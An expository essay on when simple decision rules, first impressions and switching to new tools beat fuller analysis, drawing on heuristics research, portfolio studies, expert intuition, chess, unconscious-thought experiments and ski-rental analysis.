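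Take-the-best gets its advantage from low variance. Nearly all its rivals can reproduce any pattern of answers it gives, so it can't be less biased than they are. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by changing only its search rule, so that the order of later cues took into account what earlier cues had already shown. The new version used more information and fit known cases better, but its accuracy on new cases from the city problem fell to about the level of the complex methods. Take-the-best avoids estimating how cues overlap, and with few cases such estimates mostly reflect chance.

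Ignoring overlap doesn't always help. In an artificial environment where take-the-best had no bias, it still predicted worse than the modified version because its variance was higher.

### Few cases, weak cues and overlapping cues

In 1975 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out when tallying should match or beat regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise the conditions as ten or fewer cases per cue, cues that together explain no more than about half the variation in the outcome, and cues that are correlated with one another.

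All three conditions make regression weights unstable, as the standard formula for the variance of a weight shows:

variance of a weight ≈ σ² / (n × s² × (1 − q))

Here σ² is the variation in the outcome that the cues leave unexplained, n is the number of cases, s² is how much the cue varies, and q is the share of that variation that the other cues can predict. Cutting the sample from 100 cases to 25 quadruples the variance. If the other cues can predict 80% of a cue's variation, the variance is five times what it would be with no overlap. Tallying avoids this instability because it has no weights to estimate, although its user must still know whether each cue goes with a higher or lower outcome.

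Take-the-best also does well when cues differ greatly in importance. If the ideal weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so later cues can't reverse a decision based on an earlier one. Take-the-best then always gives the same answer as the ideal weighted sum.

Simple rules and linear models also agree when one option is at least as good on every cue and better on some (dominance), because any set of positive weights favours it. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) looked for these two structures, and a third that is a looser form of dominance, in 51 natural environments and found that all three were common. This helps explain why simple rules so often match a linear model, since the exact weights make no difference on many pairs.

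### Experts, formulas and equal weights

Psychologists first noticed how well equal weights work while studying whether experts predict better than formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected 16 to 20 studies, depending on the inclusion criteria, that compared clinicians' forecasts with those from a statistical formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well or better. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority, though these averages don't show when to trust an expert's intuition.

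Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula that imitates an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. He analysed the judgments of 29 clinicians who had used scores from a personality test to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores. On average, these formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did. A likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a clinician may weigh them differently on a bad day.

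The psychologist Robyn Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). He called a model "improper" if its weights did not come from fitting it to the outcome. He tried equal weights and even random ones, each with the right sign. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome in Goldberg's problem and in a study that predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten cues.

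| Method | Diagnosis of 861 patients | Grades of 90 students |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, on average | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Formulas copied from the judges | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random weights with the right signs | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Regression, on new cases | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in both studies but beat regression only for the students' grades. This fits Einhorn and Hogarth's conditions, since the grades study had nine cases per cue, while Goldberg's had about 78 patients for each of its 11 test scores.

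When Dawes presented his results at conferences, distinguished members of the audience told him the results were impossible. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out one real flaw in the early studies, which tested regression on new cases but not equal weights. Czerlinski and her colleagues tested both methods on new cases, and equal weighting, or tallying, still scored one point higher than regression.

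Equal weights do well partly because, near the best set of weights, changing the weights hardly affects accuracy (the flat maximum principle). Suppose two cues are on the same scale and the best weight for the first is twice that for the second. If the cues are uncorrelated, a score that weights them equally correlates at 0.95 with the ideal score. If the cues correlate at 0.5, this rises to 0.98. If the ideal score correlates at 0.60 with the outcome, the equal-weight score correlates at 0.57 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. Regression can therefore gain at most 0.03 by finding the right weights, and errors in estimating them can easily lower the correlation by more than that.

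The principle covers only the weights. A score that includes irrelevant cues, or counts a cue in the wrong direction, can predict much worse than the best one. Someone still has to know which cues to include and whether each one raises or lowers the score, and Dawes thought that experts were good at this.

### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar problem when they divide money among assets. In the standard approach, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, the investor estimates each asset's expected return, how much its returns vary, and how they vary with those of every other asset. The investor then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. For 25 assets this requires 350 estimates, and for 50 it requires 1,325. The simple alternative, known as 1/N, puts an equal share of the money in each of the N assets and requires no estimates.

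DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models for optimising investment portfolios on seven datasets. None consistently beat splitting money equally among the assets in periods after those used to fit the models, on measures including the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns fluctuate). In simulations based on the US stock market, the standard model and its extensions needed about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study and still found equal shares hard to beat.

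Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor results of optimised portfolios to poor estimates of expected returns. Studies that favour splitting money equally among assets usually base these estimates on a short, moving window of recent data. After a few bad years for shares, this can produce a forecast of further losses, which few investors would believe. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equally split ones when the expected returns came from longer samples or simple assumptions. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, add that even modest forecasting skill makes optimisation worthwhile.

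These replies are consistent with the earlier result. DeMiguel and colleagues showed that investors who estimate everything from recent returns gain little or nothing from optimising. Optimising may help investors who think they know something that recent returns don't show, but only if they are right.

Comparisons published in 2026 are mixed:

- In *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026), equal shares in the Dow Jones stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 1.05, against 0.77 for a portfolio designed to minimise variance. That portfolio did fluctuate less, as intended, but its yearly return was 10% instead of 17%.
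- In *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026), optimised portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios for NASDAQ stocks, and equal shares did for the S&P 500.
- In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), 11 of 15 optimised portfolios beat equal shares over six months, and 10 of 15 did over two and a half years. For the one that the researchers tested statistically over the longer period, the p-value was 0.067, which is only weak evidence of a real advantage.

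The choice of period probably explains some of the disagreement. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, note that equal shares fall behind the overall market when a few large companies make up a growing part of it, because the rule gives those companies no more money than the rest. They also tested a strategy that shifts money between equal shares and the overall market based on a forecast of this concentration. From 1995 to 2024, it earned more than either after trading costs.

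### Are simple rules just extreme assumptions?

Parpart and colleagues accept that take-the-best can beat regression but deny that ignoring information explains its success. Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with a belief, called a prior, and revises it as data come in. A strong prior takes more data to change than a weak one.

They begin with a method called ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

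squared error on known cases + θ × (sum of squared weights)

The number θ sets the strength of the prior. When θ is zero, the model is ordinary regression. As θ rises, the weights shrink towards zero, because large weights add to the total. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the forecaster already knows which way each cue points. They prove that as the strength of the prior approaches infinity, the weights become equal in relative size. A choice between two cities depends only on these relative sizes, so the model then makes the same choices as tallying.

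A second model does the same for take-the-best. Its prior suppresses only information about how the cues overlap. When the prior is infinitely strong, the model weights each cue by its own validity, and a version that follows only the strongest cue makes the same choices as take-the-best. Regression and the two heuristics are therefore end points of a continuous range of models.

The researchers tested models across this range on Czerlinski's 20 data sets. In every one, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. For the model that leads to tallying, this held whether it learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. On this view, take-the-best beats regression because regression uses no prior knowledge and is therefore too easily swayed by a small sample. A forecaster who uses all the information but gives it less weight can do better than both. A heuristic also stops improving at some point,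 because no amount of data will make take-the-best allow for overlap between cues.

When the researchers gave both methods the correct direction of each cue in the simulations, ordinary regression beat tallying. Tallying's advantage in the earlier tests therefore came partly from cases where regression had the direction of a cue wrong, which weakens the case for tallying in particular.

I think this argument refutes the claim that throwing information away can be the best possible policy. The observed less-is-more effects still hold, because take-the-best did predict better than regression and several other methods researchers use, but that doesn't show it predicts better than every method.

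The simulations show which strength of prior predicted the test cases best, but a forecaster has to choose the strength before seeing those cases. The usual solution is to hold back some of the known cases and see which strength predicts them best, but this is unreliable with very few cases.

In *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021) reduce this problem by using the heuristic as the prior. Their models pull the weights towards the tallying or take-the-best solution instead of towards zero, so a prior that is much too strong still produces a sensible heuristic. Across the same 20 data sets, these models stayed accurate at every prior strength, while ordinary ridge regression got worse when the prior was too strong.

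### When is a simple rule exactly right?

If a heuristic amounts to an extreme prior, it should be the ideal method under certain beliefs. Several theoretical papers from 2026 try to identify those beliefs.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves that equal shares are the best choice for an investor whose beliefs would not change if any two assets swapped names. Real assets will almost never meet this condition exactly. But close to it, the loss from using equal shares stays small because it grows only with the square of the distance from the condition. This is the flat maximum principle again. The paper contains no data, however, so it doesn't show how close real markets come.

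Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give a condition that an investor can check. Dividing money equally among assets gives the lowest possible risk exactly when every row in the table of their variances and covariances adds up to the same number. If two assets have variances of 4 and 6 and a covariance of 2, the rows add up to 6 and 8, so equal shares are not ideal. The lowest-risk mix puts two thirds of the money in the first asset and has a variance of 3.33. Equal shares have a variance of 3.50, only 5% higher.

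The same condition applies to combining forecasts, with forecast errors in place of returns. Feng and colleagues blended equal and optimised weights to forecast the US stock market from 13 economic predictors, using earlier data to decide how much weight to give the equal weights. One month ahead, the blend predicted better than the historical average even where equal weights and optimised weights each did worse. This supports Parpart and colleagues on a new problem, here with the strength of the blend set in advance. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimised weights did best. The gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to the end of 2024.

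*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) claims that someone unsure how reliable their own evidence is should stop after a few cues, even if thinking takes no time or effort. In this theory, each new cue has a benefit, which is what it reveals about the answer, and a penalty, which grows as the person becomes more committed to a view of their own reliability. The person should stop when the next cue's penalty exceeds its benefit. Under further conditions, this rule gives exactly the same choices as take-the-best.

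The result depends heavily on that penalty. Bogdan acknowledges that ordinary Bayesian models with the same uncertainty do not in general lead to heuristics. It also isn't obvious why learning how reliable one's evidence is should be penalized. In the paper's simpler model, with yes-or-no cues, stopping after one cue was best in only 40 of 1,875 settings. In most of those, the first cue was almost certain and the rest were close to useless, so stopping early would have been sensible on any theory. A second model, with continuous quantities, gives a wider range.

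Bogdan also tested the idea on seven AI language models. Longer reasoning lowered their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, but not on questions with definite answers. This shows that extra reasoning can do harm, but it is weak evidence for Bogdan's idea because other explanations would fit the same pattern.

### What if information and skill aren't free?

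Parpart and colleagues say that more information is always better, setting aside the computation needed to run a model. They accept that if the intermediate models take too much computation for a brain, heuristics may be efficient approximations to them. The accuracy-effort trade-off would then justify simple rules, even when they beat regression.

The cost of looking up cues can make a simple rule the better choice even when a full model is slightly more accurate. Suppose a well-tuned model would choose the better of two used cars 73% of the time, compared with 71% for take-the-best, and each cue costs $1 to check. At the averages from the 20 data sets, the cues would cost $7.70 for the model and $2.40 for take-the-best. The model's extra 2 percentage points are worth the extra $5.30 only if choosing the better car is worth more than $265. This leaves out the time needed to build the model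 and learn to use it.

Take-the-best also requires someone to work out the order of the cues, and critics have argued that this step hides its complexity. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) reply in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* that people can get an order without learning it individually. They also simulated people who learn the order from very few cases in 19 environments. Take-the-best still did very well, provided it used the cues' actual numbers instead of splitting them into yes and no.

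An analyst who already has a table of data and statistical software can fit the intermediate model with almost no effort, and so has little reason to use take-the-best. A buyer at a car dealership who has no table and remembers only a few cases could not fit that model.

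## When is a first impression better than a considered answer?

People often have an answer before following any procedure, even one as short as take-the-best or tallying. An experienced firefighter may look at a burning building and know at once where to send the hoses. Whether to act on that impression depends on how often such impressions are right and whether more thought would improve them.

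### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers expected the officers to save time by comparing only two options, but the officers had usually considered just one.

The interviews covered 32 incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 (81%), they recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

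In the recognition-primed decision model, a fire commander recognises a type of fire from cues such as the colour of the smoke. This brings to mind what to aim for, what should happen next and one usual action. If the situation seems slightly unusual, the commander imagines carrying out the action and goes ahead if it seems to work. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action, and if they can't fix it, they turn to the next one that comes to mind. This is a form of satisficing, and experience makes the first workable action likely to be a good one.

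In one incident, a woman had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, from the metal supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and the woman was face down. He imagined moving her into position and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. The next standard device, a strap, had the same problem. He then thought of the belts firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders. These can fasten from behind, so he ordered one, having taken less than a minute to decide.

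The rescue nearly failed because the ladder belt, made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, was too loose for the woman. She slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Rope hadn't come to mind because rescuers no longer thought of it as a main tool.

The interviews show how officers choose, but not how often they choose well, because Klein and colleagues did not score the decisions. The researchers did find some errors of judgment. They also relied on the officers' memories and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. An officer who briefly weighed two options and then forgot doing so would have been counted as considering only one.

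Officers relied on recognition less when a fire was unfamiliar. In an oil pumping station fire that took almost a week to control, they used a familiar action at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They discussed many of the remaining decisions as a group and eventually brought in consultants.

Noticing that a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern can be valuable. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as usual.

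### When does experience make a first impression reliable?

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

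Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed about expert intuition, and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Both conditions follow from Simon's view that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

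Nursing in intensive care units for newborns meets these conditions. Babies developing a dangerous infection show early signs, and nurses who suspect one soon find out whether they were right. Researchers studied nurses who could detect infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. By asking detailed questions about particular cases, the researchers identified the cues the nurses were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to train new staff.

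Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader can therefore practise for decades, with clear results every day, and still find almost no reliable patterns to learn. Some traders will succeed by luck and mistake their luck for skill.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

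The conditions apply to tasks, so the same person can have good intuition for one part of a job and poor intuition for another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, but that judgment doesn't show whether its shares are too cheap. Because the analyst is often right about the first question, they may feel equally confident about the second.

People can't tell which first impressions to trust by how confident they feel. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of students at top American universities, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, gave a wrong answer that they could have checked in seconds.

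It can be hard to tell whether an environment is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein say that nobody can make accurate long-term political forecasts. Part of their evidence is that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. But that could also happen if useful cues existed and the experts had too little feedback to learn them. A better test is whether any method, such as a statistical formula, predicts the outcome better than chance.

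The conditions also don't show whether a considered answer would be better still. Formulas can beat experienced judges, especially when the cues are weak. *When should I trust my gut* (2012) compares intuition with analysis directly in two experiments, one on basketball and one on spotting fake designer handbags. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more expertise. But neither task breaks down easily into steps, which probably put analysis at a disadvantage.

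### How much skill survives in fast chess?

Chess breaks down into steps, and researchers can compare how the same players do with more and less time. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied five-minute blitz games and reasoned that they leave little time to search through possible moves. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, those with high ratings in ordinary chess should also do well at blitz.

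In three samples of blitz chess tournaments, where players had less than 5% of the normal time, results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

This correlation shows that mostly the same people win at blitz, but not that they play as well. If every player were 200 rating points weaker at blitz, the correlation would still be perfect. Burns also found that the gap between stronger and weaker players narrowed in blitz, although less so at higher levels of skill, and he accepted that search matters. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that ratings predict results less well as games get faster. They saw this as a challenge to the idea that fast recognition explains most of chess skill.

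*There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the assumption that blitz players have almost no time to work out lines of play, and links greater expertise to more accurate calculation. Strong blitz players may therefore be calculating quickly as well as recognising positions.

An earlier study by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined games Garry Kasparov played against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, but Gobet and Simon judged his play to be only slightly weaker, by about 100 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% against them. A drop of that size would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth.

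Even experts usually choose better moves when they have longer to think. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which expert players facing complex positions did better when given more time to think. Russek and colleagues cite this experiment and four other studies as evidence that both experts and novices tend to do better with more thinking time.

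How much extra time helps probably depends on the type of position. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022), players chose a move quickly, listed alternatives and then picked the one they thought best. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, which depend on the next few moves, than with strategic ones, especially under time pressure. A general impression may be enough to choose a long-term plan, but a tactical move can fail because the player overlooked a single reply.

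In chess, acting on a first impression mainly trades some accuracy for less effort. Strong players keep most of their advantage over weaker ones when they move quickly, but they would play better moves with more time.

### The jam study

Other psychologists have claimed that thinking can make a judgment worse even when there is plenty of time. The best-known evidence comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had judged to vary in quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

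The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking (a correlation of 0.55). Among students who had given reasons, the correlation was only 0.11. One explanation is that people like a jam for many reasons they can't easily put into words. When they have to explain themselves, they think of something easy to describe, such as how chunky the jam is, and give it too much weight.

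The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises several doubts about this. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they thought the researchers would check for consistency. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they could have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts' ratings, but five students are too few to settle the matter.

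It also isn't clear that agreeing with experts is the right standard. Someone who buys a jam for their own breakfast hasn't made a mistake if they prefer one that experts dislike. Wilson and Schooler's second study has the same problem, because it compared 243 students' preferences for university courses with expert opinion. They concluded only that an unexamined choice is at least sometimes worth making.

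### Unconscious thought

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, with Bos and colleagues, argued in *On Making the Right Choice* (2006) that people should think consciously about simple purchases such as towels, but leave complex ones such as cars and houses to unconscious thought. According to their theory, people can consciously attend to only a few facts at a time, but can unconsciously weigh many while distracted.

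In the standard experiment, participants read one fact at a time about four fictional cars, such as a car's mileage or boot space. One group then thinks about the choice for a few minutes, while another does an unrelated puzzle. Everyone then picks a car, and the researchers count the car with the most good features as the right answer.

In the 2006 study, 12 of the 20 people in the distracted group (60%) chose the best car, compared with 5 of the 20 (25%) who had thought about their choice. Random guessing among the four cars would also be right 25% of the time.

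The task makes deliberate reasoning unusually difficult. Car buyers can put the facts in a table and reread them, but these participants had to rely on memory. The scoring also gives a cupholder the same weight as good fuel economy. Other researchers asked participants how important each feature was to them and found that most had chosen the car their own ratings favoured, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or answered at once.

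Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students. An earlier meta-analysis by Dijksterhuis and other supporters of the theory had found a small overall benefit of distraction, which was larger under certain conditions. The new experiment used those conditions. For each choice, students read 12 facts about each of four cars or four apartments, for 2.5 seconds per fact. The best option had nine good features, two had six and the worst had three. Each student chose one kind of item after thinking and the other kind after a three-minute word search.

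| Experiment | People | Chose the best option after thinking | Chose the best option after distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2006 | 40 | 25% | 60% |
| Six experiments by supporters of the theory, including the one above | 322 | 31% | 62% |
| Large replication, both choices | 399 | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| Large replication, first choice only | 399 | 55.6% | 55.2% |

The small difference in the replication was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at each student's first choice. The first-choice results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the effect predicted by the six earlier experiments. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 89% sure that there is no effect.

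Small samples can explain much of the earlier evidence. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of picking the best car, whatever they do beforehand. With 20 people in each group, the gap between the groups typically varies by about 15 percentage points through chance. With 200 in each, it varies by about 5. If researchers mostly publish the experiments that show a large gap, readers will see an effect that isn't there. Nieuwenstein and colleagues gathered 61 results from such experiments and found that those reporting a significant benefit of distraction had relatively small samples.

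*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) combined the available studies of medical decisions by novice and expert clinicians, and found that unconscious thought did not significantly improve accuracy in these decisions either.

However, the large replication doesn't show that thinking helped either. Students who could think for as long as they liked stopped after an average of 23 seconds, and they did about as well as those who had to wait the full three minutes. They could no longer look at the facts they had read, so further thought could add little, and the value-of-computation argument implies that they were right to stop early.

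### Three ways that thinking can do harm

Thinking can make an answer worse when it draws attention to the wrong features, which is the usual explanation of the jam study. More time may not help, because a person can spend it elaborating on the same poor reasons. Looking at the options again, or checking which features have predicted good choices in the past, may help more.

Researchers have looked for the same problem in AI language models, which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on six kinds of task in which psychologists had found that deliberation makes people perform worse. In one, the task is to judge whether new strings of letters follow the same hidden rules as earlier examples. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, was 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.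 These are different models, so reasoning might not account for the whole gap, but GPT-4o also did worse when the researchers told it to reason step by step.

Reasoning clearly lowered performance in three of the six tasks and had mixed results in the other three, one of which resembled Dijksterhuis's apartment choices. A language model can refer back to all the facts while it reasons, which his participants couldn't do.

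In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. One task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Giving the models examples with known grades largely corrected this. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in both studies, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is now.

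Thinking can also lead someone to abandon a first answer that was right. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that thinking corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after thinking = p + (1 − p) × c − p × b

Suppose thinking longer corrects half of the wrong first answers but changes a tenth of the right ones to wrong ones. For a beginner whose first answers are right 50% of the time, accuracy rises to 70%. For an expert whose first answers are right 90% of the time, it falls to 86%, because there are few mistakes to correct. At these rates, thinking longer helps only people whose first answers are right less than about 83% of the time. Chess experts probably still gain from it because they rarely abandon a good move after examining it.

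GPT-4o lost right answers in this way in another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, where it had to learn labels for a set of vehicles. Most of the labels followed a simple rule, and the model saw the correct label after each guess, so it could have remembered the exceptions. When it reasoned before each guess, it tended to go back to the general rule, and it needed more than four times as many passes through the list to get every label right as it did without reasoning.

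The third danger is running out of time. A commander in Klein's study went down into a restaurant's basement to find the fire before he ordered any hoses, because he thought he would be quicker without a crew. He found it, but then had to climb several flights of stairs, fetch the crew and lead them back while the fire kept burning. Another commander was walking around a burning factory when he saw flames coming through a wall, and he ordered the hoses onto them without finishing his inspection. Looking further might have given either commander a better plan, but because the fire was growing, that plan could still have produced a worse result. Howard's weaker chess players lost winning chances in the same way.

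These causes can be hard to distinguish using accuracy alone. For example, Bogdan found that longer reasoning made language models less accurate on some questions, which could be because the reasoning focused on the wrong features or because good first answers were discarded. Recording both the first and final answers would show how often reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

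## When does learning the right tool repay its cost?

Fire commanders and chess players mostly choose between methods they already know. Someone who doesn't yet know the better method must also spend time and effort learning it before it is any use.

Suppose an analyst needs 3 hours to write a report with a familiar spreadsheet. A script would cut this to 1 hour, but the analyst would need 20 hours to learn how to write it. Each report then saves 2 hours, so the analyst has recovered the 20 hours after 10 reports. In general:

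break-even point = start-up cost ÷ time saved per use

A chart in Randall Munroe's web comic xkcd popularized the calculation of how long a person can spend speeding up a routine task before they lose more time than they save over five years. Gizmodo's *How Long Should You Spend on Making Tasks More Efficient?* gives the example of a daily 30-minute task. Cutting one minute from it saves about 30 hours over five years, so it is worth spending a whole day to make that improvement.

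Passing the break-even point isn't always enough, because time-saving projects compete for the same hours. Hackaday's *Should I Automate This* (2021) starts from the chart's result that saving 25 seconds a day justifies about 12 hours of work. An eight-hour day contains 1,152 stretches of 25 seconds, and spending 12 hours on each would take 1.58 years without a break, or nearly seven years of normal working days. It therefore helps to compare how many hours each project saves per hour spent. If the analyst writes 20 reports, learning to script saves 2 hours per hour spent. The Hackaday writer's proposed script for pasting passwords would take at most 20 minutes and save 12.7 hours, or 38 hours per hour spent.

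### When the work might stop

The analyst may not know how many reports there will be. If there is a 15% chance that the work ends after each report, the expected number is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Learning to script would then take 20 hours and save 13.3 on average. If the chance is 5%, the expected number is 20 and the average saving is 40 hours. At 10%, the average saving equals the time spent learning.

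These are averages, so the choice that is better on average can still lose the analyst time. At 5%, there is a 37% chance that the work stops before the tenth report and learning the tool takes more time than it saves. At 15%, there is a 20% chance that learning it would have saved time.

When the chance of stopping is constant, the number of reports an analyst has finished doesn't help predict how many remain. If they were right not to learn the tool at the start, they are still right not to learn it after 15 reports, unless the long run of reports makes them doubt that the chance of stopping is 15%.

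Often, though, the fact that work has continued helps predict how much is left. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives the example of someone who will ski for one day with probability 0.8 and for five days with probability 0.2. Renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $3. The skier should rent on the first day and buy on the second, because anyone who returns for a second day knows that there are four days left. This plan costs $1.60 on average, while always renting, which the average of 1.8 days would suggest, costs $1.80. Similarly, an analyst might write a client's first report with the spreadsheet and start learning the better tool when the client asks for another.

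### The ski-rental problem

Sometimes a person has no good estimate of how long the work will last. Computer scientists study this as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent or buy skis and doesn't know how many days they will ski. Researchers judge each rule for when to buy by the ratio of its cost to the cost of the best choice in hindsight, using the worst ratio over all possible numbers of days.

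A simple rule is to keep the old tool until its accumulated extra cost equals the cost of learning the new one, and then switch. The spreadsheet takes 2 extra hours per report, so the analyst writes 10 reports with it and then learns to script. The table shows the total hours:

| Reports written | Learn at once | Never learn | Learn after 10 reports | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
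| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 11 | 31 | 33 | 51 | 31 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 | 150 | 90 | 70 |

If the work ends within 10 reports, following the rule takes the least time possible. If it goes on for longer, the analyst spends 20 hours more than they would have by learning the tool at once, which would have been the best choice. But that choice also takes at least 20 hours, because it includes 20 hours of learning, so the rule never takes more than twice as long.

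In the script example, the worst case is 11 reports, which take 51 hours when the best choice would take 31, a ratio of 1.65. The ratio stays below 2 because even the best choice includes an hour of work on each report. Learning the script immediately can take 7 times as long as the best choice, and never learning it can take almost 3 times as long.

Choosing the switching time at random gives a better guarantee on average. Suppose the analyst flips a coin to decide whether to learn the tool after 5 reports or after 10. The worst case is now a total of 6 reports, which take 36 hours if the analyst switches after 5 and 18 hours otherwise. The average is 27 hours, 1.5 times as long as the best choice would take.

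With the best random rule, a skier's average cost is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the cost of the best choice in hindsight, where e is about 2.718. Cui and Dinitz (2025), in *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental*, describe an earlier result for tools that still take some time per use after the switch. The bound is then e/(e − 1 + a), where a is the new time per use as a fraction of the old. For the script, a is 1/3 and the bound is about 1.32. But the random rule has a fairly large chance of doing worse than the fixed one, so it has little appeal for someone choosing only once.

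Even a small amount of information about the future can help more than randomness. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) describes a skier who gets one signal at a random moment between the first day and the last. The signal's timing is the only information it provides, but with it the best fixed rule costs at most about 1.48 times the best choice, compared with 2 times without it.

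Someone who has a forecast but doesn't fully trust it can follow it within limits. If buying skis costs as much as renting them for 10 days, one version of Kim and Fan's rule is to buy on the day the forecast indicates, but never before day 5 or after day 20. Even if the forecast is completely wrong, the skier then spends at most 2.9 times what the best choice would have cost.

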